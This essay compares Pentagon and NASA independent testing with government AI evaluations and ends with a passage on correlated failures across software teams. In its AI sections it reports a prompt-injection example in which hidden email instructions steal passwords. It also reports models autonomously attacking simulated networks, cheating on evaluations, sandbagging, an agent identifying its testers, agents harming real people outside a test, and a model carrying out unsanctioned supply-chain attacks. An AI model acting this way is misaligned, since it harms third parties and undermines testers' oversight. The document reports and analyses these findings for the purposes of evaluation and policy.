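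With a common threat assessment, the manufacturer knows what it must design against, and nobody can excuse a failed test by saying that the testers invented an unfair enemy. But it protects against a builder who chooses an easy enemy much better than it protects against a mistake by the intelligence analysts. The director can question the assessment when the test plan comes up for approval, which gives the office a second chance to notice an omission.

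### How testers approve a stand-in for the enemy

Testers still have to turn a written threat description into something soldiers can fight. They rarely have enough real enemy weapons, so they use *threat surrogates*, such as a target drone that flies like a foreign one, a transmitter that imitates a foreign radar, or a computer model of a missile. A poor surrogate can spoil an otherwise realistic trial. For example, if the target drone is slower than the real one, the vehicle's gunners will hit more drones than they would in combat.

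The test office (DOT&E) and DIA set up a joint team in 2000, the Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA), to deal with this problem. DOT&E describes TETRA as a group of intelligence analysts, engineers, modellers and scientists who produce their own analyses and models of current and emerging threats. They help to obtain foreign equipment, which testers can use directly or study to build a copy. They also lead the checking and certifying of physical and digital surrogates.

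Under the U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 3690.15A* (2007), for example, the service validated its simulators, targets and digital models by comparing them with what was known of the real threat. TETRA oversaw the validation and the reporting, and the test office approved the validation report. That approval confirmed that someone had made "an adequate comparison of the simulation to the threat", but did not in itself mean that the two matched. A thorough comparison could show that a stand-in drone was 20 per cent too slow, and testers would then have to allow for the difference or find another drone.

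Computer models must also be accredited, meaning judged good enough for a particular use. In its March 2016 memo, *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation*, DOT&E told testers not to accredit a model until they had rigorously compared its predictions with live data, where possible, and found them accurate enough for the intended evaluation. The memo covered models of the threat environment as well as the weapon. A Department of Defense manual that took effect in December 2024, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation*, incorporated and replaced the memo.

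Live data about an enemy are hard to get. The Army can fire its own missile 30 times and compare the flights with a model's predictions, but it may have only an old example of a foreign missile, or none, and nobody can measure a missile that another country has not yet built. Analysts must then judge the model against intelligence reports, which may be the same reports used to build it. The model can agree with those reports and still behave differently from the missile the enemy eventually fires.

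## The case that a separate checker duplicates work and delays programmes

The Pentagon test office's safeguards all take time. To test a new weapon, the Army must write a test plan, wait for the office's director to approve it, find a drone that flies like a foreign one, and pay for the trial from the weapon's budget. Meanwhile, soldiers keep using the old weapon. Critics have argued since at least 1993 that the office asks for too much, and on 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth acted on that view by ordering it to shrink to 30 civilian posts.

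### Hegseth's argument

Hegseth gave his reasons in the Department of Defense memorandum *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, and that these made it harder to get the best weapons to troops quickly. He told the office to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law, and said the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

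He did not name the functions, but a critic could find plenty of overlap. The test director reviews plans and results that each service's own test agency has already prepared, and a separate Pentagon office oversees the engineers' trials during design.

Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes a stronger argument from a speech Hegseth gave that November: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that the Pentagon buys something disappointing, and operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die in combat. Until new equipment is finished, troops face that operational risk with their old equipment. A new armoured vehicle that breaks down too often may still protect its crew better than the one it replaces.

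In June 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon expected its major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years in 2019. If testing accounts for much of that time, the delay could leave troops worse off even if every fault the test office finds is real.

### What programme managers complained about

In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel on procurement law concluded that the Pentagon's operational testing office promoted unnecessary oversight, demanded too much detail in reports, limited the services' discretion over testing, and kept manufacturers out of tests even when the services wanted them involved. The next year the Pentagon proposed laws to narrow the office's authority. GAO opposed the proposals because they addressed "perceived rather than documented problems", and Congress did not pass them.

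The services' own testers made similar complaints in interviews for GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997). They said the office frequently demanded more tests than they had proposed, and that the extra tests were either unnecessary or beyond their resources. GAO examined 13 weapons and found that the two sides differed mainly in how much uncertainty they would accept before full production, with the services willing to accept more. Hegseth's speech sided with the services. The House Armed Services Committee later asked GAO to examine how operational testing "may unnecessarily increase schedule and cost", wording that POGO's *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire Again* quotes and attacks.

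In GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), some officials complained that an action officer would agree to a plan and a more senior official would then reject it. Waiting for approval was worst when a programme had a test or a production decision coming up. The Marine Corps complained that the office issued a standard test policy for all military helmets shortly before the first contract test of a new combat helmet, so the Corps had to change its procedures.

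Navy officials thought it unfair that the office marked down their P-8A patrol aircraft for lacking equipment they had decided not to fit yet. About a month before the aircraft's operational test, the Navy had postponed testing its ability to search wide areas for submarines, because a better sensor was on the way. The office still reported that the aircraft could not carry out its full range of anti-submarine tasks. When the Navy objected, the office replied that the Navy had never changed its written account of what the aircraft was for.

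### Bringing testers in earlier

The usual alternative is to involve testers from the beginning, so that they have less to discover at the end. The secretary of defense adopted a version of this approach in 1995, when he told the department to involve operational testers earlier, make better use of computer models, and combine tests with each other and with training exercises.

Under this approach, which the Pentagon calls *integrated testing*, the testers who will later judge the Army's armoured vehicle help to plan its purchase and see data from the engineers' trials as it arrives. Ordinary soldiers try an early prototype and notice the badly placed lever, and the designers move it before anyone has built a production line. Some of the engineers' data can also count towards the final operational test, which can then be shorter. Testers may also use a *digital twin*, a computer model of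 the vehicle that engineers update with data from the real one, to try far more conditions than they could on a test range.

Sharing data sooner would help even without new technology. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers historically withheld their findings until they had signed the final report, so engineers lost time they could have spent on repairs.

None of this requires abolishing the separate checker, as NASA shows by starting its independent checks early in a project. But testers who join earlier are more likely to judge a design they helped to shape. The legal limit on the director's role in developmental testing is meant to prevent this.

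Thirty years after the 1995 initiative, the Pentagon still did not routinely involve testers early. GAO reported in December 2025 that the department's test policies largely did not provide for this in traditional major programmes and the faster "middle tier", which together account for most spending on weapons. The policies call for programmes to form a test team early but don't specify when. The operational testing policy calls for testers to help write every programme's buying strategy, but the developmental testing policy does so only for software and middle-tier programmes. Neither specifies whether testers get access to digital twins. GAO also reviewed selected programmes' plans and found no evidence that they followed its recommended practices.

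The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. It had carried out none of them by August 2026, according to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Hegseth issued a further order to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements in November 2025, too late for GAO to assess. The Pentagon therefore cut back the late check before the early one was reliably in place.

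### Ten disputes

GAO's 2015 review is the best available test of the complaints, partly because GAO let the complainants nominate the cases. The office oversaw 454 programmes in the financial years 2010 to 2014. GAO asked the services' acquisition and test officials which programmes had had significant disputes with the office, and they named 42, or about 9 per cent. GAO then studied ten of these cases that it believed were among the most serious.

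In all ten, GAO found that the office had "valid and substantive" concerns. Most of the disputes had ended in the office's favour, or were about to, with limited effects on cost and schedule. Three had larger effects and needed the Pentagon's top leaders to settle them: the destroyer, the F-35 and the aircraft carrier. GAO's figures for six of the ten show the range:

| Programme | What the office wanted | Estimated or actual effect |
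|---|---|---|
| DDG-51 Flight III destroyer | Missile tests against an unmanned ship | $320–470 million, of which the Navy might recover about $230 million |
| F-35 fighter | Better equipment for imitating enemy radars and defences | About $491 million, from outside the F-35's budget |
| *Gerald R. Ford* aircraft carrier | An underwater explosion near the ship before its first deployment | A delay of one to six months |
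| Enhanced Combat Helmet | The new standard test | About 12 months and $2 million, partly for other reasons |
| Joint Assault Bridge | At least 65 cycles of laying and recovering the bridge, where the Army proposed 36; more live-fire testing | $7.2 million to prepare a vehicle for live fire; a possible delay |
| Paladin howitzer | Armour under the hull against roadside bombs | $1.6 million for five armour kits; little change to testing |

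Two of these disputes were plainly about duplication. The Army builds the assault bridge on the chassis of the Abrams tank and wanted to reuse the tank's live-fire results. The office answered that the bridge vehicle had a different number of crew and a different centre of gravity, which changed how well the vehicle and crew would survive. The Navy argued that shock trials on other ships, together with tests of separate components, reduced the need to set off a charge beside the new carrier. The office reviewed the earlier trials and concluded that they could not replace one on a new class of ship. In both cases the objection to repeating a test depended on how similar the new system was to the old one, and the builder had a reason to think they were very similar.

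Officials from one programme, an upgraded Army fingerprint database, told GAO that the office had helped them meet their schedule. The Army had failed several times to deploy the upgrade, and two military commands had asked the office to oversee its testing.

A count of disputes probably misses some of the cost, because a manager who knows what the office will ask for may avoid a dispute by writing a larger test into the first draft. It also misses some of the benefit, because builders may fix faults they expect the office to find. GAO acknowledged in 1997 that nobody could measure this deterrent effect.

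### Price, waiting time and repairs

People who say that testing makes weapons late and expensive may mean the price of the test, the time it takes, or the time engineers spend fixing the problems it reveals. The evidence differs for each.

Operational testing usually costs little compared with the weapon itself. In 2011 the test office examined 78 programmes and found that such testing added about 1 per cent on average to the total cost of buying the weapon. That is the office's own figure, and the average obscures expensive cases like the destroyer, for which the office wanted an unmanned test ship because nobody can safely fire supersonic missiles at a crew. Programmes also have to pay for the testing late in development, when they have little money left. The F-35's managers agreed that their aircraft should face up-to-date threats, but objected to paying to modernise test ranges that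 other aircraft would also use. The secretary of defense settled the dispute by finding the money elsewhere.

For the time taken by testing, the main source is a study by the office, DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014). Its analysts took 115 programmes that had slipped, most of them by between six months and 15 years, and recorded every cause they could identify:

| Cause of delay | Programmes affected, out of 115 |
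|---|---|
| Faults that testing revealed | 87 |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software or integration | 61 |
| Problems in carrying out the test | 26 |

All 26 programmes that had trouble carrying out a test also had at least one other cause of delay. This is good evidence that testing is rarely the only cause, but it doesn't show how many months testing added, because the analysts counted causes without dividing the delay between them. Some of the 26 waited for realistic targets or available ships, which a less demanding test might not have needed. In 2011, after some acquisition officials complained that testers imposed undue requirements, the Pentagon's head of acquisition commissioned an independent assessment, which found no significant evidence that testers typically cause unplanned costs or delays.

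Some of the delays did not keep weapons from troops. The Army's Patriot PAC-3 missile tops the list with a 15-year delay, because the Army put off the full-production decision after the missile did not meet all its key requirements in its 2002 operational test. The Army kept buying the missiles in two-year batches and used Patriot in Iraq in 2003. The Reaper drone's full-production decision slipped by more than seven years without affecting deliveries.

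Repairs were the most common cause of delay, and it is hard to blame the checker for them, since the faults exist whether or not anyone tests the weapon. GAO calls testing "the canary in the coal mine" for programmes that began with unrealistic plans. The director also cannot veto full production, so if the Army stops to move a lever, its own leaders or the secretary have decided that the change is worth making. Critics can fairly answer that a damning report to Congress makes it hard for officials to accept a fault, even one that troops could live with.

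They can also point out that a fault costs more to repair when it is found late. The study found that 49 of the 115 programmes discovered faults in operational testing, and 17 of those had found none in the engineers' earlier trials. According to DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, Congress complained in 2011 that operational tests were revealing problems that developers should already have found. This is the best evidence for involving testers earlier, but it doesn't justify involving fewer of them.

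### The missing sums behind the saving

By August 2026 the Pentagon had published no analysis to support the $300 million figure. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) complained in a letter that the department had refused to release its internal review or any estimate of savings. Ten months later Warren and Representative Donald Norcross were still asking who had produced the number. Congress had also ordered a report on how the reorganisation affected testing, but Military Times reports that the Pentagon missed the deadline and had still not delivered it by May 2026.

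The $300 million saving may simply be the budget the office lost. Hegseth's order removed 96 of 126 authorised civilian posts. Those posts would account for the whole saving only if each cost over $3 million, so most of it must come from contracts and other spending. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the office's budget fell by nearly 80 per cent. If that cut was worth $300 million, the earlier budget was about $375 million.

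Any estimate of the net saving would also have to account for faults that reach troops because nobody looked for them. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors government spending, told Military Times that the cuts would cost more than they saved, but that is also a prediction. GAO found in June 2026 that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. It warned of a greater risk of undocumented faults but did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with one. Quicker processes inside the office are a gain, but they do not show that any weapon arrived sooner.

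### The same costs for an AI developer

Suppose a government AI institute examines the invented company's office model before release. The company would probably pay a smaller share of the cost than a weapons programme does, because the institute pays its own analysts. But the company would still have to provide computing power, engineers to answer questions, and perhaps a version of the model with reduced safeguards.

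Waiting could cost the company much more. If the institute starts only after the company has finished its own tests and takes 30 days, the release is 30 days late and a rival may launch first. If both test at the same time, the release is delayed only by the number of days the institute finishes after the company. This argument for early joint testing is at least as strong for AI as for weapons.

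A checker that starts early may examine a version that differs from the final product. The Marine Corps planned to test a new air-defence radar using units made with one semiconductor, although it expected to build 80 per cent of the radars with another. The office insisted on testing the newer kind, and the change of material contributed to a delay of about two years. The same problem arises when an AI company keeps training its model after the institute has examined it. Much as the Army argued that its bridge was really a tank, the company may reply that the changes are minor, or that last year's evaluation of a similar model is good enough.

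If the institute discovers that a criminal can steal passwords by hiding instructions in an email, the company must fix the model, release it without access to the inbox, or accept the danger. The institute did not create that work, and an early warning might even save the company money, since it would otherwise learn about the flaw from a customer whose passwords had been stolen. But a company can often correct software after release far more cheaply than the Army can rebuild a vehicle, so it has a better case than the Army for releasing first and repairing minor faults later. That case fails if the company lets anyone download the model, because it cannot then recall the copies.

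## The case that AI threat models are too unlike weapons and spacecraft software

Unlike objections about cost or delay, some technical objections are about whether a government check would work at all. General-purpose AI models may differ so much from armoured vehicles and flight software that methods borrowed from NASA and the Pentagon would give the wrong answers. Government AI institutes have now run enough of their own tests to show which of these objections matter in practice.

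### Checking a product that has no specification

NASA's analysts check software against written requirements, and the Pentagon's testers have a written account of what each weapon is for. A verifier of a general-purpose AI model has no equivalent document covering everything it might do, because the developer trains the model on a vast amount of text, trains it further to follow instructions, and lets users decide what to ask.

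This rules out complete verification but not validation. *Endeavour*'s approach routine failed because its requirements were wrong, so NASA already had reason to check more than whether software meets its requirements. Two of the questions NASA's analysts ask, about forbidden behaviour and adverse conditions, make sense even for a product with no specification.

Developers also put some limits in writing. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working programs to exploit them, all without human help. A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. An outsider can test a model against this definition, although people may disagree about how many systems count as "many" and which count as well defended.

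Heidy Khlaaf, among others, wants to apply established safety engineering to AI. She has written about regulating AI like nuclear energy, and her *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) cites work on industrial hazards and on test scenarios for driverless cars. She also wrote a hazard analysis framework for language models that write code, with Pamela Mishkin and others. Hazard analysis is a systematic way to work out how a system could cause harm, and an engineer can do it without a full specification. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises "weakened AI risk thresholds", a concern that applies whenever people treat the novelty of AI as a reason to require less of it.

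The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a branch of this work called system safety engineering. Engineers in this branch study how the parts of a system interact, because an accident can happen even when no single part has failed. In the email attack on the invented company's office model, for example, the mail program, the model and the password store each do what their designers intended.

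This reply works well for a particular product. The company can write a requirement that its office assistant never send passwords outside the firm, and a checker can test that. The reply is weaker for the underlying model, which other people may connect to tools the developer has never seen.

### Measuring an ability that changes

Army engineers design a vehicle to reach a certain speed and then check that it does. AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, and what they find depends on how they test.

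Testers have an important choice to make about how much text a model may read and write during a task. They measure this in tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it allows 2.5 million tokens for each of its short hacking tasks so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate its usual measure of progress.

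A model can also change while its name stays the same. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The first completed a long simulated attack on a company in three of ten attempts, and the second did so in six of ten. The second also completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment in three of ten attempts, which the first never did. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced part of a public disagreement about Mythos Preview to this change. Some people who thought it about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had relied on tests of the earlier version.

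Testers can deal with much of this by stating the version, tools and token limit with every result, and by retesting after a significant change. Weapons testers face a milder form of the problem, as the Marine Corps did when it changed the semiconductor in its radar.

But even with careful records, a failed attack is hard to interpret. A model that completes an attack has the ability, but one that fails may lack it, or the testers may have given it too few tokens or poor tools. AISI calls its latest results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), but someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know the most it can do.

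The space and defence offices do offer a useful precedent for designing tests. A weapon tested against a weak enemy looks better than it is, just as an AI model tested while poorly equipped looks safer than it is. Both mistakes favour the builder, so in both fields there is good reason for someone else to set the test conditions.

### Estimating the chance of something rare

When NASA's engineers defended the Shuttle's boosters, they could at least count motor firings and tests of similar joints. Nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters, so an analyst can't estimate their likelihood by counting past cases.

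Engineers estimate the risk of accidents that have rarely or never happened by breaking each accident into steps, estimating the chance of each step, and combining the estimates. The *International AI Safety Report* cites nuclear power as an industry that uses mathematical models of risk, with numerical limits set by regulators. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes applying this approach to AI.

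Suppose criminals using an AI model have a 10 per cent chance of getting into a given firm's network. If they get in, the model has a 30 per cent chance of taking over the network, and there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody stops it in time. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 1.5 per cent. If the criminals attack 100 such firms and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent.

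A laboratory test can inform only the 30 per cent figure. The other two figures depend on criminals and on firms' security staff. The calculation also treats the firms as independent, although they may all run the same faulty program. It does not account for criminals being able to pick the weakest firms.

Those limits are serious, but military analysts accept similar ones when they write threat reports about weapons an enemy has not built yet. The shortage of past cases therefore makes AI threat modelling less exact without setting it apart from the older work. Cases are also starting to accumulate. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

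### A 32-step attack on an invented company

AISI's simulated corporate attack, "The Last Ones", shows how an institute turns a threat into a test. AISI says in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that it built the simulation because its earlier tasks measured separate skills, while real attackers have to combine dozens of steps across several machines, over hours or weeks. The scenario follows the usual stages of a break-in at a large organisation, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

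Experts built a network of about 20 computers in four sections and deliberately left a route through it. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that testers score progress by milestone, so they can see a model improving long before it completes the whole attack.

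The comparison with people is less solid because AISI only estimated the time a human expert would need, at about 20 hours. For its separate suite of short tasks, AISI timed experts on over a third and estimated the rest. Only a few people have attempted the longest of those tasks under timed conditions.

CAISI (2026), as the US centre was then called, used the same simulation in a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The results from both institutes show how quickly scores rose:

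| Model | Average progress, out of 32 steps | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 in 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 22 | 2 in 10, then 3 in 10 in a later report |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Not stated | 6 in 10 |
| Strongest US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

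The figure of about 22 steps for GPT-5.5 comes from a chart in The Decoder. Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons, because three successes in ten are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The step averages are better evidence of the trend, since even failed attempts contribute to them.

AISI concluded from the first complete attacks only that Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network if someone directed it to and gave it access. The simulated company had no security staff, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how the model would perform against a well-defended firm.

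### The harder test that lasted one use

AISI then built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The model has to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

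The biggest change in Zero Energy was that AISI left no deliberate route to the goal. A successful model has to find its own route instead of following one the designers had imagined, as in "The Last Ones", so a success can reveal a weakness that the designers missed. AISI still chose the company, the attacker's starting point and the goal, so the test cannot reveal kinds of harm that fall outside those choices.

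In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 it completed, and a technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate of at least about 74 per cent, by the same standard as before. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

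AISI had set up the network incorrectly, so the models could reach internal systems from the start without breaking through the outer ones, though they still had no login details. Mathur quotes AISI's acknowledgement of this in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately. The results are therefore better evidence of what the models can do after a break-in than of whether they can break in.

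The test was easier than a real attack in other ways. Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody to respond to alarms. AISI had switched off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and the network used none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

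Zero Energy is also the best evidence for the objection about speed. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from cursdeguvernare.ro, adds that AISI had been raising its forecasts all year and progress was still faster than it predicted.

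In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would more than double while engineers spent five months building a test. Pentagon analysts also have to forecast, but they may look 20 years ahead in a threat report for an armoured vehicle. Haigh told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

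Running an existing test is much faster than building a new one. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the two institutes published their assessment a week later. A government institute can keep up with new versions as long as its test is still hard enough. Once the best models solve the test every time, the institute can't use it to tell which of them is more dangerous, and it needs another test. It therefore has to keep a team building new scenarios even when it has no model to examine.

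### How far behind is a Chinese model?

The US centre has used its tests partly to compare countries. It found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released, though behind the leading American models.

Cost and adoption concern a trade ministry as much as a threat modeller. How far these Chinese models lag can still matter for safety, because anyone can download many of them. If downloadable models are six months behind, dangerous abilities that a few American companies now control will be widely available in about six months.

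Estimates of the gap depend on what the institutes measure. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. That figure covers several subjects, including mathematics and software engineering. AISI looked only at hacking and found that the same model performed like leading closed models released four to seven months before it. AISI's figure is more useful to an official who wants to know when criminals will have such hacking tools.

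The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came closer to describing a threat. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a public set of 41 tasks about turning known software flaws into working attacks, and it never achieved the most serious kind of attack. The strongest models achieved that kind in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work. They called the assessment preliminary because the way they had to run the model limited them to a few tests.

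### OpenAI's account of Astra and AISI's

GPT-6 Astra is a good case for comparing an institute's findings with the developer's. OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, and later released Astra as its first model at that level.

Zero Energy closely matches the second condition in OpenAI's definition, because the target was well defended and AISI gave the models a goal but no further guidance. The result therefore supports OpenAI's rating. AISI published it about three months after Astra's release, so it served as confirmation rather than a warning. Confirmation has some value even when a developer admits a danger, because calling a model dangerously capable also advertises its power.

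OpenAI also claimed that when testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy cannot be used to check those figures, because AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled. The risk to the public depends on the safeguards as well as the models' abilities, and OpenAI's figures are the only evidence about the safeguards in this comparison.

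The two accounts agree less closely on Astra's behaviour. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI praising the model for "respecting task boundaries". AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Both statements could be true, since a model may keep to its task in ordinary office work and exceed it during a hacking exercise. But anyone who read only OpenAI's praise would have had no reason to expect AISI's finding. AISI obtained it by asking what the model might do without being told to, much as NASA's analysts ask about forbidden behaviour.

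### Where the older offices are a guide

Zero Energy is more like the work of the Pentagon's threat specialists than the trial of a new vehicle. The Army runs a vehicle trial to find out whether its own equipment survives an enemy, whereas AISI uses Zero Energy to find out what the model, acting as the enemy, can do to a typical target. The Pentagon does something similar when it obtains a foreign missile and measures its performance. Both AISI and the Pentagon have to ask whether their stand-in is realistic enough, although AISI's stand-in is the company under attack.

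AISI has not yet matched the Pentagon's use of ordinary troops in testing. The models attacked Zero Energy on their own, and AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

NASA and the Pentagon offer little guidance on testing a product that can respond to the test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so a tester has to examine how a model got its score before trusting it. In another experiment, an AI agent running in a closed test environment worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its operators, despite precautions. AISI has also assessed ten methods for detecting *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, a problem that missile testers don't face.

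The military keeps weapons tests on ranges because they can injure people. AISI has had more trouble containing its tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people outside the test. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. By 1 October it could resume most of the work. It ran the Zero Energy test with the internet off, which made the test safer but less realistic.

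## How much a second analysis adds when both analysts can miss the same thing

A government institute that writes its own list of dangers can still miss the ones the developer missed. Software engineers met the same problem when they tried to make critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer ran all the versions and used the majority's answer. The idea came from hardware, where a spare part helps because two parts seldom wear out at the same time. But *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that a similar conclusion "is not immediate for software". Programs fail because of design mistakes, and two designers can make the same mistake.

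### Counting what escapes both teams

Suppose an AI model could cause harm by 100 different routes. For each route, let A be the chance that the developer's team misses it and B the chance that the government's team misses it. Averaged over all the routes, the chance that both teams miss is:

average of (A × B) = (average of A) × (average of B) + covariance of A and B

*Covariance* measures how far the two chances rise and fall together. Each route has two differences, A's chance minus A's average and B's chance minus B's average, and the covariance is the average of their product over all the routes. It is positive if the routes that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the other, and negative if each team tends to be good at the routes the other finds hard.

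Suppose two teams each miss 20 of 100 routes on average. If their misses are unrelated, the covariance is zero and an average of 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 routes are missed by both. Now suppose the same 20 routes are hard for both teams, and each team misses a hard route with probability 0.8 and any other route with probability 0.05. Each team still misses 20 on average, but both miss 0.8 × 0.8 × 20 = 12.8 of the hard routes and 0.05 × 0.05 × 80 = 0.2 of the others, or 13 in total. If the 20 routes that are hard for one team are all different from the 20 that are hard for the other, an average of fewer than two routes are missed by both.

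| How the two teams' misses are related | Covariance | Routes both teams miss | Routes both teams find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 4 | 64 |
| The same 20 routes are hard for both | +0.09 | 13 | 73 |
| Each team has a different hard 20 | −0.0225 | 1.75 | about 62 |

In practice, nobody can see the routes that both teams missed. An institute can only compare its list with the developer's, and in this example the two lists agree most when both teams have missed most of the dangers. Close agreement is therefore poor evidence that the lists are complete.

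Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled teams that all work in the same way. A and B are then equal for every route, so the covariance cannot be negative. Unless every route is equally hard to find, such teams will miss the same routes more often than they would by chance, even if they never speak to each other and belong to separate organisations with their own managers and budgets.

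In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods. Their paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, shows that such differences make joint failures less likely. In theory, the covariance can even be negative. In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, and thought it more likely that the covariance would be positive but smaller.

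They also warned that a second method can be very different from the first and still be too weak to help much. In the example, a government team that missed 65 routes in 100 at random would leave 0.2 × 0.65 × 100 = 13 undiscovered, the same number as a team with the developer's skill and blind spots. A less expert team can therefore help as much as one that resembles the developer's, but if it missed 80 routes in 100 at random, 16 would go undiscovered.

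### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. Each student wrote a program to examine simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other.

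Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. The published statistics imply that unrelated failures would have produced only about 126 cases of two or more programs failing on the same input.

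About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. One of these involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at a given point is 180 degrees when that point is in the middle and zero when it is at an end. More than one student checked only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson blamed incomplete analysis of the possibilities, not the specification. A threat model that covers criminals writing code but omits instructions hidden in an email has the same kind of gap.

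Working at separate universities and having more experience did little to prevent programmers from making the same mistakes. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several of the shared faults.

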